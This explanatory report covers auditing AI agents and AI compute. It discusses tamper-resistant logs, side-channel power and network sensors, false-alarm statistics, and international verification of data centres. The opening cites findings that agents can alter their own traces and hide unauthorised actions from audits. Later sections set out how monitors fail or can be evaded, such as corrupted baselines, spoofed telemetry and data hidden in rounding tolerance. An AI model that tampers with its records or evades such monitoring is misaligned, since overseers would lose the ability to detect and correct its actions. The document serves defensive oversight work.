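A record must also stay out of the agent's reach after it is written. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, found that nine of the ten agents they tested could alter their own traces. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that agents still seem fairly bad at concealment, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces. Rein nevertheless argues that developers should treat the systems that record agents as security-critical infrastructure and whatever an agent writes as untrusted input.

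More frequent audits don't remove the need to protect records from the agent. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can take an unauthorised action and try to hide it. In the model, a higher chance of an audit deters some violations but encourages the agent to hide the rest more thoroughly. Random audits may therefore deter an agent only if the evidence survives its attempts to hide it. This prediction is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the effect in deployed agents.

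Giving each record to a different team provides some protection against tampering. In Zhao's example of the March emails, the operator supplies the agent's log, the identity team exports the log of permissions, and IT exports the gateway's deliveries. An agent that controlled its own log still couldn't change the other two records. But all three teams work for the same firm, and nobody outside it holds a checkpoint. In a dispute between the firm and a client, the client has reason to want a record that the firm can't edit, such as the model provider's copy in Dai and colleagues' tests.

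Retention periods also have to overlap. Suppose the firm keeps the agent's log for a year, but the gateway deletes its entries after 90 days. In the second month, an auditor with a complete gateway log could support the claim that the agent sent no external email. By the fifth month, only the agent's log is left, and the same claim is undecidable under Zhao's rule. The firm could reconcile the logs before deletion and have an outsider keep the result, but later auditors would then have to trust whoever compared them.

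Longer and fuller records create a privacy problem. AgentSight captures prompts and replies in readable form, and Dai and colleagues' ledger stores every exchange with the model. At a law firm, either one would be another copy of confidential client files. The firm could keep the contents and give an outsider only the hashes, times and number of entries, so that the outsider could detect a later deletion without reading the contents. A firm might also ask its model provider not to store its calls, which protects the clients but removes the provider's copy as a check on the firm.

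Outsiders can learn more by inspecting the recording system itself, if its owner lets them in. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the OpenAI exercise. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. Without inside access, the evaluators would have found it hard to produce their coverage estimate, and other outsiders would find it about as hard to check.

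### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system once it is in use. According to Zhao, under the 2026 amendment the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

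Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use high-risk systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A law firm's document agent may well fall outside the high-risk class, and then none of these duties would apply.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, has circulated as a draft international standard. The European prEN 18229-1, also a draft, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Zhao, standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging in September 2026. Even when a European standard is finished, following it gives a company a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

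Article 12 does not require a second writer, a checkpoint held by an outsider, or an estimate of how many events the log misses. Zhao found no current guidance that specifies which records would settle a particular claim. AIMS, an IETF draft on authorising agents, requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. The required fields include the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log written entirely by the harness could apparently meet these requirements and still lack the midnight email.

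## What can physical and network sensors show?

Sending the midnight email that the harness never logged still required some computing and network traffic. A sensor on a power cable or network link might detect these without relying on the harness. Such a sensor measures a *side channel*, a physical or statistical by-product of computing that reveals activity.

When a chip's transistors switch, current surges through it, and *Application Inference using Machine Learning based Side Channel Analysis* (2019) attributes a device's electromagnetic emissions to these surges. The energy ends up as heat. More work usually means more switching, so power draw tends to follow the workload. Clark, Ransford and Fu pointed out in 2012 that activity stands out more on energy-efficient computers because they use less power when idle. The signal also spreads beyond the power cable. In *Exploiting HDMI and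 USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024), Arefin and Serwadda inferred what a graphics chip was doing from the power at the computer's ordinary USB and HDMI ports.

Encryption hides the contents of network messages, but anyone on the route can still measure each message's size, timing and direction.

### From a reading to an alarm

A power reading is of little use unless the inspector knows how much power the machine draws when it does only permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a mock inspection of one Nvidia H200, a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most large AI models). The operator declares that the GPU will only run a finished model (*inference*) or sit idle. The inspector wants to know whether it also does *training*, which adjusts the numbers inside a model.

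Kimpson first recorded a baseline of the declared work. A coil around the GPU's supply cable sensed changes in the current, and software split the recording into five-second windows and computed 25 features of each, mostly about how the current fluctuated. An algorithm called an isolation forest then learned what normal windows look like, without any examples of training. It scores a window by how easily it can be separated from the rest.

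The threshold was the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. To avoid reacting to one odd window, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

On the test day, short episodes of training interrupted ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That figure is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the GPU was idle for nearly all of those hours and the monitor covered less than half an hour of declared inference. It raised no alarms during that inference, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour (the upper 95% limit).

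The last step is to find out what caused an alarm, because this monitor's alarm means only that the GPU did something unlike the declared work. When the GPU ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates and so produced no trained model.

### When the baseline is wrong

Normal activity changes from day to day. Kimpson built a baseline from about four minutes of one inference run, and it flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same work on other days. A baseline that covers several days should wrongly flag less normal activity.

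Somebody can also forget to record a permitted activity. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day, which an owner would notice at once. A subtler mistake was to leave idle time out of the model of normal work but include it in the recordings used to set the threshold. Idle windows then scored as highly unusual and raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so the inspector would have thought it was working well.

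An inspector can expose this kind of failure with a *positive control*, which means running some training on purpose and checking that the monitor detects it. The working monitor flagged every window of the control, while the broken one flagged 0.17%. Kimpson warns that the control has to resemble the activity the inspector is worried about, since a monitor can catch an obvious case and miss a subtle one.

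The operator could also corrupt the baseline by doing undeclared work while the baseline is being recorded, so Kimpson recommends that the inspector witness the recording.

### From medical devices to AI chips

Early research on power monitoring tried to detect malware on small, specialised computers. Hospitals often can't install antivirus software on medical devices, so Clark, Ransford and colleagues monitored the devices' power draw from outside in *WattsUpDoc*. The lead author told Sarvestani (2013), in *Hacking*, that the system detected at least 94% of known malware and at least 85% of previously unseen malware.

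Electromagnetic sensors can follow a program in finer detail. LASSES, a system described in *Control Flow Graph Modifications for Improved RF-Based Processor Tracking Performance* (2018), picks up a processor's emissions without touching it, estimates which part of the program is running, and looks for steps that the program's structure doesn't allow. According to *Towards Scalable EM-based Anomaly Detection For Embedded Devices Through Synthetic Fingerprinting* (2023), electromagnetic methods have detected the insertion of just a few instructions, but they need a fingerprint of every normal state of the program. That may be feasible for a device that runs one small program for years, but an AI agent that keeps writing and running new scripts has no fixed set of normal states to fingerprint. Earlier methods also achieved their high accuracy in controlled laboratories, according to *Detecting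 Code Injections in Noisy Environments Through EM Signal Analysis* (2022).

Researchers who study AI chips usually ask a coarser question, whether a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings the GPU reports about itself, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external coil like Kimpson's. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole facility.

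| Study | Setup | Result | What was new to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, one reading a second | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work mistaken for training | GPU models: 100% accuracy on eight of the nine when left out of training, at least 99.4% on the other |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | AI models, but not the machine |
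| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | All 188 episodes caught | All training, but not the machine |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility, five-minute windows | At least 96% of training detected, at a 1% false-alarm rate | Fresh simulated runs; no real facility |

Rahman and Tajdari have the best evidence that a detector can work on an unfamiliar machine, but this depended on training it on a variety of hardware. Detectors trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

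Kimpson also tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings, which came from the same type of GPU and a similar probe. When a model was processing prompts, one classifier labelled 2.4% of the windows as training. The other, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, labelled all of them as training. Processing prompts is an ordinary part of inference, so an inspector who installed the second classifier without testing it locally would have accused an honest operator almost continuously.

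The facility meter relies on a rhythm in power use. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites some evidence of this from real data centres, a study in which synchronised peaks left training clusters with only about 3% of their power capacity spare, compared with 21% for inference. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because longer averages blur the rhythm. They wrote their own model of inference power and have not checked it against real traces, so the 96% is a prediction about real facilities.

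### Size and timing of encrypted traffic

Chat services usually send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption roughly preserves the size of each piece, so a longer word makes a larger packet. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of these packets to recognise whether an encrypted conversation was about a chosen topic. The observer only needed to monitor traffic between the user and the service, without decrypting it.

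Agents' tool calls produce further traffic patterns, which *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used to identify which agent a person was using. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tests whether an observer can identify the model, the type of prompt and the task of a group of agents, including when the observer sees only part of the traffic. It warns that laboratory performance may not carry over to real networks. All three works treat traffic analysis as a threat to privacy, and large providers have begun to disguise packet sizes in response. Auditors who rely on those sizes will therefore lose some evidence.

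More simply, an auditor can check whether there was any traffic. Suppose an outside provider runs the model behind the law firm's agent, and the agent's machine has only one network connection, with a recorder on it. Each new tool call has to arrive in a reply from the provider. If the recorder was working and no packets came from the provider between 23:00 and 01:00, the model issued no tool calls in those two hours. A script the agent had started earlier could still have sent the midnight email, but the recorder would then show traffic leaving the machine at midnight.

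This is good evidence of inaction and needs no classifier, but it is available only when the connection is quiet. Suppose the hourly mailbox checks and other routine traffic normally upload 40 kilobytes an hour, with a standard deviation of 5 kilobytes. A 2-megabyte contract would be obvious. A 4-kilobyte email would add only 0.8 standard deviations, and if the hourly totals are normally distributed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect about 20% of such emails. If the agent also spent the night sending case files to its model, even the contract might be hard to detect among the permitted uploads.

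### What false alarms cost

A sensor that raises a false alarm in 1% of hours would raise about 88 a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. If it detects 80% of the actions the owner cares about, and the agent takes one such action a year, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If each false alarm took two hours to investigate, the owner would spend more than four working weeks a year on them, and would probably stop taking alarms seriously well before the year ended.

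A second sensor of the same quality can help whether the owner investigates only when both sensors raise an alarm in the same hour or whenever either one does. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of hours, or about one hour a year, and both detect an action with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

| When the owner investigates | False alarms a year | Actions detected | Share of alarms that are real, at one action a year | Probability of an action after a silent hour, from 5% |
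|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 88 | 80% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Both of two sensors do | About 1 | 64% | 42% | 1.9% |
| Either of two sensors does | 174 | 96% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column assumes a 5% prior probability that the agent acted in the hour in question. Requiring both sensors to agree makes an alarm much stronger evidence of action, but makes silence weaker evidence of inaction. The bottom row is more useful to an owner who wants to conclude that nothing happened, because it requires silence from both sensors, but that rule produces an alarm roughly every two days. The owner could keep both rules, respond at once when the sensors agree, and review alarms from a single sensor only for the weekend in dispute.

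The number of false alarms depends on both the false-alarm rate and the period it applies to. The 1% rate in the facility simulation applies to each five-minute window, which would mean about 1,050 false alarms a year. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a method that adds up the evidence from successive windows, and it raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. This method works for training runs because they last for days or months, but it can't help detect an email, which is sent within a single window.

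Test results can also make alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Well over half of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training, and about 97% of the windows their classifier labelled as training really were. If only one window in a thousand were training, that share would fall to about 3% with the same error rates.

### When both sensors fail together

The multiplication above fails if the same event can trigger both sensors. Let $f$ be each sensor's false-alarm rate and $\rho$ the correlation between their false alarms. The chance that both raise one in the same hour is

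$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

With $f = 0.01$ and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 0.0021, or 18 joint false alarms a year instead of one. With a correlation of 1, the second sensor duplicates the first, and the owner again gets 88 false alarms a year. Correlation also makes joint misses more likely. If the two sensors' misses have a correlation of 0.2, the chance that at least one sensor detects an action falls from 96% to 93%.

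A shared power supply can correlate the errors of different sensors. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) used one current probe at a workstation's GPU and another at the input to its power supply. Probes like these have separate instrument noise, but a disturbance on the mains could affect both. Power equipment can also smooth fluctuations before they reach a meter. In the facility simulation, a power path that strongly suppressed fluctuations near the training rhythm cut detection to roughly half, and a second meter behind the same equipment would have lost the same signal.

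Clock errors cause a different problem. Suppose a power meter and a network recorder both get the time from a server that is an hour slow. Their records will match each other but not the mail gateway's. An auditor might conclude that the machine was idle at midnight when the readings were taken at 01:00.

Software can also make two good instruments fail together. If one program processes both sets of readings, a faulty update can stop both from reporting. Two sensors that share a baseline recording also share its omissions, so an activity missing from a baseline like Kimpson's could set off both at once.

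Kimpson and colleagues caution that a real facility's false alarms could be correlated over weeks, for example because a background job keeps running. A week of alarms might then have a single innocent cause, and a single fault on Monday might explain a week without any. To estimate how often two sensors err together, an owner could record a long period of known inactivity and count the alarms they share, then repeat the exercise with planted actions and count the shared misses. A power meter and a network recorder are likely to share fewer misses than two power meters, because an action that barely changes the power draw may still send a packet.

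### Busy, but doing what?

The same power draw can come from very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an Nvidia A100 used per arithmetic operation. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because more precise arithmetic takes more energy. A GPU that used 200 joules could have done anywhere from about 10 trillion to about 250 trillion operations.

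The paper then calculates how much undeclared computing a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, the amount is 1.16 times everything the machine could have done at full speed on its declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 1 because some kinds of operation run faster than the declared kind. A real machine may not be able to reach this upper limit, but the paper constructs a case that hides at least 0.41. If the inspector can also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and other restrictions apply, the limit falls to 0.059. Power readings are therefore much more informative when somebody can check them against the work itself.

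The law firm could learn little about the midnight email even from an exact count of operations. Writing a two-line message to a client takes about as much computing as writing one to a stranger. The GPU is also in the provider's data centre, where it may serve many customers at once, so its power draw doesn't show whose agent was active. Sending the email needs no GPU. It takes a moment on an ordinary processor, and the extra power is easily lost in the noise, as the earlier calculation for weak signals showed.

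Sensors are better at ruling out large or long activities than small or brief ones. A low, steady reading from a working power meter all weekend is strong evidence that a GPU did not train a large model in that time, but very weak evidence that the firm's agent sent no email.

### Who controls the sensor

Rahman and Tajdari's readings are convenient because Nvidia's GPUs already provide them, with no measurable loss of speed. But software on the monitored machine reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls this software could report false values, and no improvement to the classifier would fix that. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. If the operator owns the hardware, their method needs a protected way to read the values, signatures on the values in transit, and attestation of the monitoring program. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes building checks on a GPU's programs into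 the chip, which would require the auditor to trust the chip's maker. These checks increase running time by an average of 4.6%.

An external probe avoids this dependence, but someone has to enter the building to install it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need people on site continuously, and inspectors under an international agreement would also have to negotiate that access. The installer also decides what the sensor covers. ESAIL, a research laboratory at Heidelberg, notes that the sensors on a chip measure only that chip's consumption, not the whole system's. Kimpson's coil missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board, and a sensor that detects nothing may likewise be on the wrong cable.

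One partial check is to compare two instruments under different control. Rahman and Tajdari did this for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, using a smart plug at the wall to confirm the GPU's own power readings. The plug measured the whole computer, so the two values would not match exactly but should rise and fall together.

The law firm could fit a meter and a network recorder for much less than a data-centre inspection would cost, but it would have to keep both out of the agent's reach. Many meters have a web page for their settings and store their readings on an office server. If the agent's account can open that page or write to that server, the agent may be able to change the evidence, and the readings are no more independent than the harness's log. The same applies to the baseline and the alarm threshold, which are also stored as files. A separate team could hold all of these on a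 network the agent can't reach, and occasionally run a positive control without telling the people who run the agent.

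## How could outsiders check that a data centre did no undeclared work?

A power meter can show that thousands of chips in a data centre were busy all month, but not what they were computing. Proposals for checking a whole facility therefore start from a *workload declaration*, in which the operator lists the jobs it ran and the models, data and code each one used. An outside verifier, such as a regulator or another government under a treaty, then has to check whether the list is accurate and complete.

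*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four tasks. The verifier has to check that the declared jobs ran as described, that they followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that nobody has a secret data centre. A cheating operator needs only one weak spot, so the scheme is about as reliable as the task the verifier does worst. The paper considers only work that would occupy thousands of AI chips for months, such as training a leading model.

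### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A country declares its material and facilities, and inspectors consider the declaration's correctness (everything in it is accurate) and completeness (nothing is left out).

Iraq is the best-known case of a declaration that passed routine checks but was badly incomplete. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and accounted for the material Iraq had declared there. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier visits had concentrated on declared material, so they gave little evidence about anything else. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model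 agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared locations.

AI computing is harder to inspect than nuclear material in some ways. An inspector who doubts a measurement of plutonium can weigh it again next year, but only records or sensor readings from the time can show whether a chip was idle during a given hour. The same chip can also switch from permitted to forbidden work with nothing changed except code and data. The IAEA can keep the same threshold for decades, treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a bomb can't be ruled out. But the computing needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, so a margin of error that is acceptable today may be too generous in a few years.

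### Saving snapshots during training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early detailed scheme for checking large AI training runs. Firmware, the built-in software on each chip, would occasionally save whatever part of the model's *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) was in the chip's memory. The operator would separately keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.

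An inspector would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator to match each snapshot to a transcript. Repeating the relevant part of the training should reproduce the snapshot. If the operator has no transcript that leads to a snapshot, the chip it came from probably took part in an undeclared run.

The scheme tests whether the operator's list is complete as well as correct, because the snapshots come from the chips themselves. This works only if the operator can't interfere with the firmware and the inspector knows about every chip. Shavit therefore wanted governments to track chips from the factory onwards. But hundreds of thousands had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all.

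Baker and colleagues describe a broader version in which chips sign a certificate for each job, including inference. Each chip could also keep a secure count of its certificates, which would show if any had been deleted.

### Recomputing a random sample

Repeating a month's work in full would take a second data centre, so the verifier repeats only a sample of segments. A segment could be the training done between two saved copies of the weights or, for inference, a batch of customers' requests and the model's replies.

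The operator must hand over hashes of its records before the verifier chooses the sample. Otherwise the operator could prepare accurate records for the chosen segments and invent the rest. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking inference on computers run by strangers, draws its samples only after the operators have committed to their results.

If a share $q$ of the segments is false and the verifier recomputes $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

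$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If 1% of segments are false, a random sample of 300 has a $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$ chance of including at least one of them. The total number of segments hardly matters, provided it is much larger than 300. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that a sample of 3,200 would raise it to 96%.

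The formula holds only if the verifier recognises every false segment it recomputes. If it recognised four in five, the 95% would fall to 91%. An operator might also fake plausible records without having done the work, so Baker and colleagues add tests intended to make this impractical. Sampling is unlikely to catch a record that joins two different training runs and presents them as one, because only the segment at the join is false. If there are 10,000 segments, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

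These checks test only the work that the operator declared. The verifier samples jobs from the declaration, so it can never pick one that the operator left out.

### When honest reruns disagree

Rerunning a computation may not give the same answer, even if the original was reported honestly. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a language model, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different replies.

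Their method avoids this problem by comparing the reply token by token. The operator and the verifier first agree on a random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. The verifier then feeds the prompt and the operator's reply into its own copy of the model and checks which token that copy would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. Where they don't, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives, and the verifier scores how far the operator's choice was from its own. It averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the variation among honest runs. The verifier can process the whole reply at once, so checking often has three to five times the throughput of generating.

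Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights. When an operator secretly used weights compressed to 4 bits each, the method distinguished the output from honest output almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler saving, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the operator also records compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens can be enough to detect the 4-bit weights. But the fingerprints only show that the model processed the text. An operator could write any text, run it through the model and get valid fingerprints.

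The method is weaker when the verifier has to allow for different hardware, because honest results vary more across several kinds of GPU. With one of the three models, the standard score could then no longer reliably detect a small change in how random the replies were. With matching hardware and software, it needed a few thousand tokens to detect that change.

False alarms also add up over a sample. Karvonen and colleagues tested their methods at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a verifier used that rate for each of 300 segments, and the errors were independent, an honest operator would have a 95% chance of failing at least one check, the same as the chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of its work. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, the verifier could flag only about one honest segment in 6,000, and would probably need longer segments to avoid missing real departures.

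Engineers can also prevent much of the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text in the usual way, recomputes it with the additions in a fixed order, and releases each token only after this check. If the operator and the verifier also use the same hardware and software, the verifier can reasonably demand an exact match.

### Committing to all traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every network link between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. Each device would overwrite the parts of each message that could carry hidden information, even out the timing, and hash the contents. Only the hashes would go to the verifier. The operator would keep the data and, when challenged, would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

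Each hash is a checkpoint for one group of messages. The verifier can look for omissions by tracing the traffic back to declared jobs. If the provider of the law firm's model had such a device, a reply that told the harness to send the midnight email would have left a hash. If the provider then deleted the reply, it would have no data to match that hash.

The device records what leaves the data centre, so it can miss work whose results stay inside, such as training an undeclared model that is used only within the building. Cankaya and colleagues say that taps on the internal links would help detect such work, and they plan to describe these taps separately. Their design also assumes that the monitored links are the only way out, so somebody still has to check the building for other connections.

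The tolerance that verifiers allow for rounding also lets an operator hide some information in the model's replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every reply and the chips are never idle. Exact reruns need no rounding tolerance, so they would help against operators who leak data deliberately as well as catch careless ones.

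A verifier could also limit how much data the chips may exchange. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, five of which include limits on bandwidth or delay. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished model, so slow links between groups of chips could make large training runs impractical while still permitting inference. A limit on the data centre's external link would slow the removal of a finished model. A terabyte takes 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second and about three months at 1 megabit a second.

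Limits on the speed of connections between chips work less well if developers learn to train over slow connections. The *Summary* (2026) of recent papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, includes one on how far such distributed training threatens controls on computing and what countermeasures are available.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 *accelerators* (GPUs and similar AI chips). In a 30-day month it has 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million accelerator-hours. If the verifier confirms that declared jobs used 6.9 million of them, undeclared work can have used at most

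$$7.2 - 6.9 = 0.3 \text{ million hours}, \qquad \frac{0.3}{7.2} \approx 4.2\%$$

Outsiders can put an upper limit on undeclared work by calculating how much computing the machines could have done and subtracting the work a verifier can account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

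The 0.3 million hours would equal about 417 chips working all month. The chips may have spent many of those hours under repair or waiting for work, but without further evidence the verifier can't distinguish an idle hour from a hidden one. If power meters showed that the chips were idle for 0.2 million of those hours, the limit would fall to 0.1 million, or 1.4%.

An operator can hide a large job in a small percentage of unexplained chip time. Two thousand chips working for two months would use 2.88 million chip-hours, and an operator that saved the job's progress could take those hours from the monthly remainder in under ten months. An operator with a million chips and the same 4.2% gap would have the equivalent of about 42,000 chips continuously available. The verifier therefore has to total the unexplained hours across months and facilities.

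The sampling test also affects this limit. If the 300 segments represent equal amounts of computing and all pass a reliable check, the verifier can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the declared work was false. Adding 1% of the 6.9 million declared hours, or 69,000 hours, raises the possible undeclared work to 369,000 hours, or 5.1%.

More seriously, recomputing a job shows what it produced but not how long it should have taken. Baker and colleagues note that AI chips may run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have arranged it. If the declared jobs needed 10% fewer hours than the operator claimed, undeclared work could have used up to 0.99 million hours, or 14% of capacity.

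Baker and colleagues suggest three partial remedies. The verifier could allow only the hours that an efficient operator would need, estimate the number of operations from power readings, or check that the chips' physical signals fit the declared work. The first remedy would penalise an honest operator with poor software, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier help such operators become more efficient. Power readings alone leave very wide limits on the number of operations, as the earlier calculations for a single GPU showed.

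A verifier could also check the chips' memory, because a hidden job has to store its weights and data somewhere. In a sketch by Baker and colleagues, the verifier sends the chips enough random data to fill most of their memory, then asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so if a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory still holds 76 gigabytes of random data, it has only 4 gigabytes left for anything else. This would be most useful for chips the operator says are idle. For busy chips, the verifier could instead check that the declared model's weights fill most of the memory. Either check covers only the moment when the verifier runs it, so the timing would have to be hard to predict.

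Capacity accounting, like a power meter, can help rule out a large training run but not the writing of a single email, because that takes only a tiny fraction of an accelerator-hour.

### Data centres nobody declared

Both calculations assume the verifier knows about the facility. If a second building, unknown to the verifier, held another 10,000 chips, all of its work would be undeclared, but neither the 95% nor the 4.2% would change.

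Koopmanschap and Barten think finding such buildings is the hardest part of verification. They report that the research organisation Epoch AI identified sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large, visible facilities, so a determined search could find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but inspectors can't tell from an owner's name which building to visit. Satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so a secret copy of the example facility would be close to that limit.

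Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a verifier could track new ones from the factory and inspect random samples to confirm that they are still where their owners say. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to trace. Inspectors could visit suspicious buildings, and could check new data centres for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities.

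People can also reveal what satellites and sensors miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. They propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, where each could check part of the employer's declaration against what they know. If every employee has to go, the employer can't identify a whistleblower by who visits.

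If a secret project needs 50 people and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With ten people, the chance falls to 18%, and an employer would choose the ten it trusted most. Automation could shrink the group further. States can also use their intelligence services to look for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

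### How much of this exists

| Mechanism | State of development |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews, inspections and cameras | In use in other fields, such as finance and nuclear safeguards |
| Comparing a model's replies with a reference copy | Working software, tested on three fairly small models |
| Recomputing segments of training | Limited experiments |
| Signed certificates from chips | A limited open-source version, on security features that are probably breakable |
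| Hashing all traffic at the edge of a data centre | A design whose main components exist, with no full demonstration |
| Accounting for chip-hours and memory | Proposed, with some of the necessary sensors tested on single machines |
| A secure facility that both sides trust | Proposed |

Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade the technical mechanisms until much more research is done. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) are more confident. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a treaty that they believe would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, although the political will does not yet exist.

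The difference is partly that their treaty would rely less on understanding what running chips are doing. In its 2025 version, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, chips move into monitored facilities, and inspectors have them switched off if the inspectors can't verify the work. Confirming that a chip has no power is much easier than confirming that it did only permitted work, but any useful work the chip might have done is lost.

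### Secrecy, cost and tampering

Recomputing a job requires the operator's most valuable secrets, including its weights and training data, and sometimes its customers' conversations. Baker and colleagues propose a *trusted cluster*, a small facility where the verifier supplies and guards the computers while the operator controls what leaves the building. The verifier would learn little more than whether a job passed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, likewise proposes combining a mutually verified data centre with special-purpose hardware in existing data centres.

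Scher and Thiergart call infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". One small precedent is a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute used chips' security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But even with a perfect trusted cluster, the operator would have to keep every conversation that might need to be recomputed. That would be a problem for a law firm that had asked its provider to keep none.

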